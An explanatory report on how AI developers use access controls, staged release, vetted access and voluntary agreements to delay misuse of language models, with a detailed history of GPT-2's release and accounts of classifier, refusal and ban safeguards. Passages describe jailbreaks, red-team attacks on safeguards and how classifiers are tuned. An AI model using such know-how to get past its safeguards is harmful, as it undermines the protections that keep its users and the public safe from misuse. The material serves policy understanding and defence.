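# Access controls and voluntary agreements among AI developers as a way to delay misuse of language models

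## What are access controls and voluntary agreements supposed to achieve?

Language models are programs, trained on large amounts of text, that produce text, code or actions in response to instructions. People use them to draft letters and write software, and some use them to commit fraud or hack. Since 2019 the companies that build the most capable models have tried to limit misuse, meaning deliberate harmful use by people, through access controls, which restrict who can use a model and on what terms. The same companies have also promised to hold some things back and to run certain tests before a release. These promises are called voluntary agreements because no law enforces most of them. The two depend on each other, because one company's access controls do little good for long if a rival gives away an equally capable model.

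### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A model's abilities lie in its weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that a modern model consists of layers of simple connected units, and that a weight is a number giving the strength of one connection. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes on billions or trillions of examples. The process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The trained weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model, copy it or train it further without paying for the original training.

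An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and users send their requests over the internet to the developer or a licensed host. There are many arrangements in between, but for misuse the important step is making the weights public. Zhang (2026) writes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the developer can update the filters that block harmful requests, monitor use, revoke a customer's access or shut the whole system down only until the weights become public.

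Sites that host models can take one down, and Bengio and colleagues think this deters many casual abusers. But a takedown does not remove the copies people have already saved, and anyone with a copy can retrain it on harmful examples until it stops refusing harmful requests. Weights can also become public without the developer intending it. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to researchers on request, and a week later they were online for everyone, as Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. All of this can happen across borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international interest.

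### What people might do with a model

Covert propaganda was one of the earliest worries. Investigators often catch influence campaigns by finding the same paragraph posted under many names. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) point out in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* that a language model can word every post differently, and can write fluently for a propagandist who barely knows the target country's language or culture. This makes campaigns cheaper to run and harder to detect.

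Fraud relies on the same fluency. In phishing, a criminal sends messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money. Bernardi and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a criminal uses a model to write tailored messages to a company's staff, gets into the systems of an arms manufacturer and sells what is there to a foreign state. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes a real case, reported in 2019, in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. They used a speech generator rather than a language model, but the weak point was the same, since people take a familiar manner of speaking as proof of identity.

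For hacking, the clearest example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that its developer, Anthropic, chose not to release. Anthropic states in *Project Glasswing* that the model has identified thousands of previously unknown flaws in critical software. Finding such flaws takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair them or to exploit them. Some attackers already use less capable AI. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies' own security analyses show criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in their operations.

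Help with weapons is the most serious worry and the one with the least direct evidence. Zhang recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest public model, might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. That is much weaker than finding that the model would help them. But several developers were in a similar position in 2025 over novices and biological weapons, and they released their models with extra safeguards as a result.

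### Four forms of restraint

A developer's simplest option is to withhold a model by keeping it in-house after training. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace with development, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). A company can withhold a model without outside consent, but it must prevent staff from leaking the model and intruders from stealing it. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, public case of stolen weights, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-equipped attackers. Withholding works only until another developer releases an equivalent model.

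Staged release means publishing a model in steps, usually smaller versions first, and looking for harm between steps. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019. A developer can also start with a small group of users and widen it. The time between steps is of little use unless people outside the company study the early versions and report what they find, and other laboratories don't publish an equivalent of the full-sized model in the meantime. If the last step is to publish the weights, the developer loses control of the model at that point.

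Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, used the term "structured access" for letting people use a model through a controlled channel without being able to copy or alter it. Shevlane argues that a model is both a piece of information and a tool, and that a developer can let people use the tool while keeping the information private. Publishing a model with part of the information withheld is a poor substitute, because it doesn't separate good uses from bad ones. Researchers at Microsoft, worried about the offensive output of a chatbot called DialoGPT, published the model without the last piece of code needed to make it produce text. Users couldn't generate text unless they found replacement code online, which gave them full use of the model. A developer that offers its model as a service can at least try to separate good uses from bad, because it sees who is using the model and for what.

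Under vetted access, the developer also checks who the users are and what they want the model for. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, which it opened to launch partners including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Vetted access needs more cooperation than withholding a model does, because the cloud companies that host the model have to apply the same rules and the approved users must not pass their access on. For some kinds of misuse, the developer also needs help from outside its own service. Goldstein and colleagues observe that a social media company will struggle to tell whether a propaganda campaign used a language model unless it can work with developers to trace the text.

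Agreements among developers extend any of these practices from one company to many. Some are publication norms, which are shared expectations among researchers about what to publish and when. Others are voluntary commitments, such as the documents twelve companies published or revised in 2025 on how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Agreements require the cooperation of more parties than the other practices do, because they need every developer able to build a comparable model, including commercial rivals and companies in other countries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asks for action by companies, by democratic governments, and by the United States and China together. He wants the field to slow down because he fears losing control of AI as well as misuse.

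Researchers who choose not to withhold their work often argue that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to disregard that argument and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They have a point, because if every laboratory expects the others to publish, all of them will, including those that would have preferred to wait. But the advice suits a group that can coordinate better than a laboratory acting alone, which may give up credit or revenue and gain very little time.

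### The argument from delay

None of these measures is likely to keep an ability scarce for good, because training a model with that ability becomes cheaper. In 2020, the computing power to train OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues report that 29 organisations had, by 2024, trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 needed.

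Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* bases the case for delay on two cost trends. The most advanced model costs more to build every year, so a government can monitor the frontier by watching the few companies with the largest computing clusters. But any fixed level of ability gets cheaper every year. For example, the number of people who could build or run a model that can help a novice attack the US power grid keeps growing, and the hardware they need keeps shrinking. Restraint by the leading developers therefore delays criminals' access to such an ability but seldom prevents it.

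Toner calls the time before that date an "adaptation buffer". It opens when people can clearly foresee what attackers will soon be able to do, and it closes when the ability is widely available. Developers can lengthen it by holding models back or by testing them earlier to give more warning. What defenders can do in the interval depends on the threat. In Bernardi and colleagues' phishing case, the company could make its employees' names and addresses harder to find, train staff to recognise suspect messages and cut the number of people who can open sensitive files. It could also plant false documents among the real ones, so that a successful thief has less to sell. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment to defend against engineered diseases, but disclaims expertise in the subject.

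Project Glasswing follows this argument closely. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, saying that the software industry needed time to prepare, as Willison wrote that day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, plus $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets the same condition for slowing the whole field: "we must make wise use of the time we gain."

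Delaying misuse helps somewhat even if defenders do nothing in the meantime, but how much depends on the harm. Fraud consists of many small crimes, so a year without a better tool for it prevents some of them. Delay alone helps much less with a rare catastrophe. An epidemic started a year later kills just as many people, unless screening or vaccines have improved by then.

The length of the delay also depends on the attacker. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are capable enough to apply a piece of research but not capable enough to have produced it themselves. Withholding research hinders these people most because they gain the most from its publication. Withholding a model may hardly delay a state with its own AI laboratories, and it does not delay someone who could not operate the model anyway. If the developer withholds only the weights, this hinders groups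 that cannot afford the training, while withholding the underlying idea hinders skilled teams that had not thought of it.

This claim is often made together with a stronger one, that restraint can prevent misuse altogether. Toner finds the stronger claim in a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who propose tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards so that terrorists never obtain a catastrophically dangerous model. Toner agrees with them about the danger, but she argues that permanently restricting access to a technology that keeps getting cheaper would require increasingly invasive controls, which would still become less effective over time.

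Different evidence would refute the claim that these measures prevent misuse and the claim that they delay it. If a rival publishes an equivalent model after a year, prevention has failed, but the argument from delay can still hold because it assumes that rivals will catch up. That argument fails if nobody uses the year to fix the weaknesses that misuse would exploit, if those weaknesses can't be fixed, or if AI advances so fast that the buffer is too short to use. Toner concedes that AI could advance that fast, and is pessimistic about the world's chances if it does.

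Restraint also has drawbacks, mostly for honest users. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that a filter that keeps virology from a would-be bioterrorist also keeps it from students and from scientists fighting disease. Open weights let people without hundreds of millions of dollars study a model or adapt it to a neglected language. Advocates of openness therefore ask about marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. If a release adds almost no risk, delaying it has almost no benefit. This test is fair for a single release but less reliable for a long series of them, because, as Bengio and colleagues warn, small increases in risk that each look acceptable can add up to a large one.

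### Where the idea came from

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by 26 authors, grew out of a February 2017 workshop at the University of Oxford for specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, drones and counterterrorism. Machine-learning researchers at that time shared most of their work openly, often including the source code. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked whether it might sometimes be right "to abstain from or merely delay publishing" for the sake of security. They had a precedent in computer security, where people who find a dangerous flaw in a program commonly tell its maker first and the public only after the maker has had a chance to fix it.

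In the report, Brundage and colleagues raised several measures as open questions for study: assessing the risks of research before publication, serving AI tools from a central provider without disclosing how they work, and sharing some results only among trusted organisations. They warned that companies might use talk of misuse as cover for ordinary commercial secrecy. They also wrote that limiting the spread of code would probably not succeed fully on its own, because not everyone would comply and a determined, well-funded attacker could resort to espionage. They had more hope of reducing the risk from less capable attackers.

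Three of the authors, Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, worked at OpenAI at the time. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 a year later, it called the decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the computer-security term for telling a product's maker about a flaw before making it public. The analogy works only if someone can produce a fix during the delay. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that this would be possible as often for AI, since no software update can stop people from trusting a voice they know.

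## What happened when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages?

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as OpenAI's previous model. When given two sentences about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 continued with a plausible news story that included a biologist from the University of La Paz. OpenAI acknowledged in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it took a few tries to get a good sample, and that about half the samples were reasonable on familiar subjects such as Brexit. The model also sometimes made factual errors, such as describing fires burning under water.

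AI researchers normally published a model along with the paper describing it. OpenAI published the GPT-2 paper, the smallest of the model's four versions and the code for producing text from it. It withheld the three larger versions, the training data and the training code. OpenAI said it was worried that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abuse or fakes, and automate spam and phishing. It admitted that the decision might be wrong and knew that other researchers could rebuild the model. It claimed only that withholding the model would limit how many organisations could do so at first and give the field time to talk.

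*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral study based on 42 interviews with AI researchers and others in the field, describes how OpenAI decided to release GPT-2 in stages. A senior employee, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled people asking OpenAI not to release the model before the American midterm elections of November 2018. That winter, Cameron used the model to generate fake news about Theresa May and Miley Cyrus, and the samples alarmed colleagues.

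Cameron also gave two motives that had less to do with the dangers of GPT-2 itself. First, OpenAI wanted to change publication norms before much more powerful models arrived, so withholding GPT-2 was partly "a symbolic thing". Second, OpenAI wanted to shape the discussion before a competitor did. In January 2019, Google researchers had listed writing long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a similar model.

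### The dispute over withholding

Some AI researchers thought the decision was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). OpenAI had briefed journalists before the announcement, and researchers resented that reporters had tried the model before they could. OpenAI maintained that it was running an experiment in how to handle high-stakes research, and its 2018 charter had already predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing. Shevlane explains that the suspicion was still hard to dispel because a powerful new ability brings scientific credit as well as risk, so a laboratory that warns about its own model also seems to be boasting about it.

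Other critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 had beaten the previous best model by only 0.8 on a standard test, "So it's dangerous now." The test measures perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better, and GPT-2 had lowered the record from 18.3 to 17.5. The critics were right that OpenAI had mostly enlarged a known design. But OpenAI was worried about the model's ability to write coherent pages of text, which an average prediction score measures poorly.

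Jeremy Howard of the teaching and research group fast.ai, who had helped develop some of the methods behind such models, agreed that GPT-2 involved no great technical leap. He still thought the demonstration mattered, because every layperson he had spoken to was stunned by it. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), published the day after the announcement, set out a case for releasing the full model. Howard estimated that anyone could train such a model in a month on 80 rented chips for about $50,000, or perhaps twice that after trial and error. A foreign government trying to swing an election could easily afford this, but many small organisations could not. Withholding the model would therefore leave the tool with the people most likely to do serious harm and keep it from people who might use it to identify and answer disinformation.

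Howard's argument is strongest for states and weakest for spammers, who might not spend $100,000 on a tool but would happily download one. He also saw some merit in OpenAI's approach. He expected a replication to take at least a couple of months, and he thought a warning was worth having because people seldom prepare for a threat until they see it. His conclusion on whether OpenAI should release the model was "Frankly, I don't know." The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* sided with OpenAI, on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

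### The second version and Grover

In May OpenAI published the second version and began to call its approach staged release. It first gave the sizes of the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, and later as 124, 355 and 774 million. OpenAI judged the 355-million version riskier than the smallest but much less risky than the full model, which produced coherent text more easily. It also believed that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million version. Other factors it considered included signs of real-world use, demand for harmless uses, and how much human help the model needed.

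OpenAI shared the two larger versions with selected partners, who could not pass them on. By August it had four partners, at Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. Everyone else could study a published collection of GPT-2's output, with about 250,000 samples for each combination of model and settings. Most researchers therefore had to wait as long as spammers for the larger weights, and many said OpenAI was obstructing the research needed to understand the risks.

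An OpenAI policy employee, whom Shevlane calls Robin, answered that AI researchers could help with technical questions such as detection but had no idea how somebody might use a model to topple a government in East Africa. OpenAI was talking to disinformation experts about that. Robin's reply is fair about propaganda, but it does not explain why researchers who worked on detection got so little access. Rowan Zellers of the University of Washington told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group only a demonstration of the second- or third-largest version. The group could not have the weights or change how the model picked each word, and Zellers said, "We kind of just did everything ourselves."

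Between April and late May 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model similar in design to GPT-2. They trained it on news articles, and users could steer it with a headline and a web address. Readers rated its propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The researchers also adapted Grover to detect machine-written news, and argued that this showed why defenders needed the generators.

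The Grover team made nearly the opposite choice from OpenAI about access. It published the training code, the smaller generators and detectors of every size. It did not post the largest generator publicly, but gave it to researchers who emailed the team. Zellers looked them up on Google, and thought an educational address helped. "I think the biggest danger is not releasing it," he told Shevlane, since nobody could prepare for a model they had not studied. Shevlane doubts that study alone would have been enough. Websites would have to run everything their users write through a detector, and a future model might imitate people too closely for any detector to work.

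### The student who changed his mind

In early June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had replicated the full GPT-2 and planned to publish it on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. Leahy had never worked with this type of model. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that the project took him around 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. Google gave him the rest of the computing free through a programme for researchers. He later told Shevlane that Google's contribution was worth around $43,000.

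Leahy had assumed that OpenAI was hoarding information out of greed. Three of its staff spoke to him for an hour, and Jack Clark, who led the policy team, told him more about possible misuse than the announcement had. Leahy came away less sure of himself but still inclined to publish. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the safety of very advanced AI, then granted that publishing GPT-2 would do little direct harm. But he argued that somebody would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and by then researchers would need to be used to letting one another delay a release without ridicule.

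This persuaded Leahy, who did not want to be known as the first person to break such a norm. Six days after his announcement, he explained in *The Hacker Learns to Trust* that he would not release the model. He still stood by most of what he had written about the technology.

Leahy's model was much weaker than OpenAI's. With OpenAI's help, he compared the two on three tests and reported the scores in his *Addendum*. On one test, OpenAI's model had a perplexity of 8.6 and his copy 109; on another, the scores were 37 and 202. Leahy doubted that his copy was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2, though he thought somebody might use it as a shortcut to a better model. His restraint therefore delayed misuse very little, if at all. Still, the episode shows that conversation can change the mind of somebody outside the big laboratories, at least when he has publicly invited people to try.

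### The Brown replication

OpenAI published the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on 20 August 2019, together with some of its partners' results. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell had asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72% found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had first picked out some of the GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist would, so the 72% figure reflects what someone could produce with GPT-2, not what GPT-2 produced alone.

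Detecting machine-written text was also proving difficult. OpenAI thought a working detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, but existing methods were only about 90% to 95% accurate, and less if somebody had trained the model further. The gap matters because people write most of the text online. Suppose a model wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a website, and a detector judges 95% of posts of either kind correctly. It would catch 95 of the machine-written posts but also flag 495 written by people, so about five in six of the flagged posts would be false positives. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch nearly all the machine-written posts and wrongly flag about ten others.

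These results support withholding the model more than publishing it. OpenAI wrote that the findings on credibility had made it more cautious, but it kept to its schedule. It planned to publish the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version gave it a reason not to. By then, it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-sized model.

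Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, released a replication of GPT-2 called OpenGPT-2, whose weights anyone could download. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training it at about $50,000 of cloud computing, the same as Howard's estimate, and reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. Shevlane compared the scores and found that OpenGPT-2's were generally a little worse than those of the full GPT-2 but better than those of the 774-million-parameter version that OpenAI had just released.

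The students had no experience with language models. They adapted the training code that the Grover team had published and kept most of its settings, so Grover's partial release made the full replication easier. They had to rebuild the training data from OpenAI's brief description by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. People were still downloading that collection, OpenWebText, close to 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

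Like Zellers, the students had wanted to study GPT-2 and could not get it. They had emailed technical questions to the researchers who built it and received no answer. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on replication being difficult. They reasoned that since two beginners had managed it, many others could too, so defenders might as well have the model. But Shevlane learned that the beginners had used $500,000 worth of free Google computing to train ten models, the first of which was the best. Gokaslan thought a more frugal person could have done it for under $10,000 by making one attempt and waiting more than a month.

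Google also provided computing for Grover and for Leahy's copy of GPT-2. Gokaslan believed that Google wanted published work showing how easily its chips could train large models, at a time when doing the same on Nvidia's chips took much more programming. Google asked the students to release their model quietly because it did not want newspapers to report that it gave out "lots of dangerous compute". Nvidia responded to the same competition by publishing code for training a model with 8.3 billion parameters, but it withheld the weights. The cost of training did not limit replication to groups with money for long, because a company that sells computing had a reason to pay for it.

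### The full release

In September researchers at the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model slightly larger than GPT-2. Users could ask it for text in a particular style, such as that of a Reddit conspiracy theory forum. The researchers had worked through a list of questions from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and civil society groups, but had not contacted OpenAI's policy team. The Grover team published its largest generator the same month, reasoning that other large models were now available.

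OpenAI published the full GPT-2 on 5 November 2019, almost nine months after announcing it. Cameron admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. Publicly, OpenAI stressed that it had kept to its original plan, although larger models had since come out, to give the field a complete example of a staged release to learn from. It also hoped that the weights would help people detect GPT-2's output.

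A further Cornell survey had made the release easier to justify. Readers rated the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, giving the 355-million-parameter version 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI reasoned that the full model added little to what anyone could already download. This argument from marginal risk is sound as far as it goes, but the larger rise came with the 774-million version, which OpenAI had already released in August. The scores also don't measure how much labour a model saves a propagandist, which was the original worry about producing fakes at scale.

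The Middlebury researchers, who study terrorism and extremism, trained copies of GPT-2 further on material from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The copies could then produce propaganda for each ideology. This showed that an extremist group could adapt the model, but not that any group had tried to or that the propaganda would have persuaded its readers. Automatic detectors did poorly on the generated text, but the researchers thought the detectors could still give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion.

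OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text. The company did not consider this accurate enough for the detector to be used alone, and wanted people to combine it with human judgement and information about where a text came from. OpenAI published the detector for other researchers to build on, while acknowledging that propagandists could use it to practise evading detection.

OpenAI had also been looking for misuse since February, and reported "no strong evidence" of any. It had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

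### What the delay achieved

Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success and estimates that a malicious person could download something like the full model after about four to seven months. OpenGPT-2 appeared just over six months after the announcement, later than some critics had predicted. An assistant professor at New York University had been confident that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two.

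Part of the delay came from other groups' cooperation. Hugging Face, a company known for sharing its models openly, trained its own GPT-2 and declined to release a bigger version before OpenAI did. The Israeli company AI21 Labs held back its larger model out of respect for OpenAI's staff, although it thought they had overestimated the danger. Researchers at Facebook and Harvard kept a 1.4-billion-parameter model private. These groups gave up little by waiting. One Hugging Face employee told Shevlane that the company had expected OpenAI to publish soon anyway. Companies could order their staff to hold a model back, but universities had little power to do so. OpenAI needed restraint from too many people, because anyone who could pay for roughly $50,000 of computing had to cooperate.

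It is much harder to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. The absence of known misuse before November might mean that withholding a dangerous model had worked, or that the full model was never much use to criminals. Misuse might also have gone unnoticed, because OpenAI could not monitor what people did with weights they had downloaded. The policy team was also stretched, and in April one of its members had warned Cameron that they were nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions.

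The evidence from the autumn tentatively suggests that the danger was small. By November, anyone had been able to download the 774-million-parameter version or OpenGPT-2 for eleven weeks. If criminals had been waiting for a model of this quality, signs of misuse might have appeared by then, and OpenAI reported none. But eleven weeks is a short time for someone to build an influence campaign and for others to expose it. The delay also did not leave defenders much better protected, since OpenAI did not recommend using even the best detector available by the end of it on its own. The case for the delay rests more on the useful practice it gave the field in coordinating than on any harm it is known to have prevented.

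Later models soon made GPT-2 look harmless. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a paper in May 2020, had over 100 times as many parameters, and OpenAI offered it only through a controlled service. Willison (2024) noted in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20* that by May 2024 the smallest version of GPT-2 could be trained from scratch in 90 minutes for $20. OpenAI had never withheld that version, but by then people could freely download models much larger than any GPT-2.

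Looking back on the decision in 2024, Jack Clark, who had moved to Anthropic, drew a comparison with financial trading, where a person can be right about what will happen and still be unlikely to get the timing right (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

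## How does access through a controlled service limit misuse?

OpenAI could not see what people did with GPT-2 once they had downloaded it. When it released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the weights private and let only approved users send requests to the model. Shevlane notes that OpenAI had commercial reasons for this, but OpenAI also feared that people would use a downloadable GPT-3 to mass-produce disinformation.

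Structured access needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use a model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls keep people from altering or copying the model to escape the use controls. Some laboratories that print DNA already work this way. They screen each order for danger and send the customer the DNA without giving access to the printer. Shevlane counts GPT-3 as an early example of structured access, but not GPT-2, because a smaller GPT-2 was worse at everything, including harmless tasks, and people could freely alter the versions they had.

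A developer can limit how a language model is used through the design of the model itself or through procedures for its use. For example, a company that doesn't want its model to diagnose illnesses could remove medical text from the training data, or it could turn away customers who want a diagnostic tool. Procedures are easier to change later, and they work best when the model runs on the developer's own machines. A developer can also try to protect a model that runs on the user's computer, for instance by encrypting the weights so that they work only with a secret key. Shevlane considers this difficult because the developer cannot watch what the user does.

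### How OpenAI ran GPT-3

OpenAI sorted the possible uses of GPT-3 by risk. It considered some tasks generally safe, such as pulling keywords out of a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. Outside companies could build products on GPT-3 with OpenAI's approval. OpenAI did not want anyone to build a chatbot that would talk about anything, though its documentation suggested that one limited to mathematics would probably be acceptable.

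A company could build a mathematics chatbot on GPT-3 without retraining the model. Its program would add each user's question to the end of a template of sample exchanges, including one in which the chatbot declines a question about the 1996 presidential election, in the hope that GPT-3 would follow the same pattern. The template would pass through OpenAI's servers with every question, so OpenAI could in theory notice if the company removed it. A model's developer can also cap the number of requests from each user. This slows down spammers and anyone trying to collect enough answers to train a copy of the model, a technique called distillation.

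Approving products one at a time suits a service with few customers. At the end of 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the kind of open-ended chatbot it had not wanted others to build, and let the public sign up without explaining how they planned to use it. Services as large as ChatGPT have to rely on software for most of the checking.

### One request, from sign-up to ban

Suppose someone pastes an online shop's code into Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, and asks the model to find security flaws. That person could be the shop's own programmer or a thief.

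A user first needs an account, which usually gives the provider an email address, a payment card and the connection's approximate location. Companies use the location to block whole countries, but users can disguise it with a VPN, a service that routes their traffic through another country. The provider therefore knows little about who is using an ordinary account. When the US government told Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026, the company cut off everybody because it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

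The user also accepts terms that forbid uses such as hacking. These terms warn off people who want to stay within the rules and give the company grounds for closing an account later. They do not detect misuse, and the thief will accept them as readily as the programmer.

The request then goes through classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check what the user asks and what the model answers. Anthropic sets them to block clearly dangerous requests, such as building a chain of attacks, and also requests that could just as easily come from a defender. A search for flaws in a shop's code could come from either an attacker or a defender, so the classifiers should stop Fable 5 from answering. Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead. Opus 4.8 also takes over from Fable 5 on certain requests about biology, chemistry and distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level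 model for general use* (2026).

A classifier works only from the text, which doesn't show whether the user owns the shop. To allow for this, Anthropic adds what it calls a safety margin by also blocking requests that are probably harmless. It made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A week before the launch, Anthropic had written in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release of such a model. It said the difficulty was making them both strong and precise. Anthropic seems to have made its safeguards strong enough in time for the launch by giving up much of their precision.

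Anthropic's first biology classifier was very broad and blocked harmless questions from honest users. Over the following weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules with expert advice to let more of these questions through. It estimated that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months. The safeguards may now make little difference for most work. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the November 2026 version of the model scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks with the public safeguards and 75.3% without them. The effect is far larger for security researchers and biologists, because the safeguards target their fields.

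If a request gets past the classifiers, the model may still refuse it, because Anthropic has trained it to turn down dangerous requests. The model can take account of the whole conversation but cannot check the user's story either. People sometimes find wording, called a jailbreak, that gets past these defences. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers attacked Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic still expects someone to find one eventually. It aims to make jailbreaks either narrow or very difficult to produce, and to notice quickly when one works.

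A developer needs records to notice misuse that no single request would reveal. Anthropic keeps conversations with Fable 5 for 30 days so that it can look for patterns such as one account asking for the flaws in fifty unrelated shops. This deters customers with confidential material, so Anthropic has been preparing a system that monitors records stored on the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, some approved security customers who already had a no-records agreement with Anthropic may keep it, even for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's most capable model for hacking. For these customers, Anthropic relies mainly on having vetted them beforehand.

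Staff investigate suspicious activity. They can read what a user typed but can't see what the user did with the answer, and they often need a tip from elsewhere. After a lead from WhatsApp, for example, OpenAI found a Cambodian fraud ring that ran investment and romance scams (OpenAI, *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation*, 2026). Offenders also increasingly spread their work across several companies' models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), so each company sees only its own part.

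The last step is to ban the account, but the person behind it can open another or switch to an open-weight model. The same 2025 report describes a probable Russian influence campaign that had returned to ChatGPT after an earlier ban. A ban hinders offenders more when the company makes it harder to open a new account.

### The Russian and Iranian operations

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts, one originating in Russia and one in Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes both groups in unusual detail because the operators typed so much about their own work into ChatGPT.

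The Russian group worked in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. It ran a body called the Social Research Center through an invented person and hired local researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These researchers produced much of what the centre published themselves, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports on their activities for their superiors. They also used it to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread far enough to draw official denials.

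Those reports helped OpenAI catch the operators. In NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, compared them to anyone else who uses AI to save work. In one report, the operators claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then responded to a Polish news story about it.

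Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated this operation 5 on a six-point scale of how far influence campaigns spread, the highest rating it had ever given. The rating warrants some caution, because OpenAI found that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

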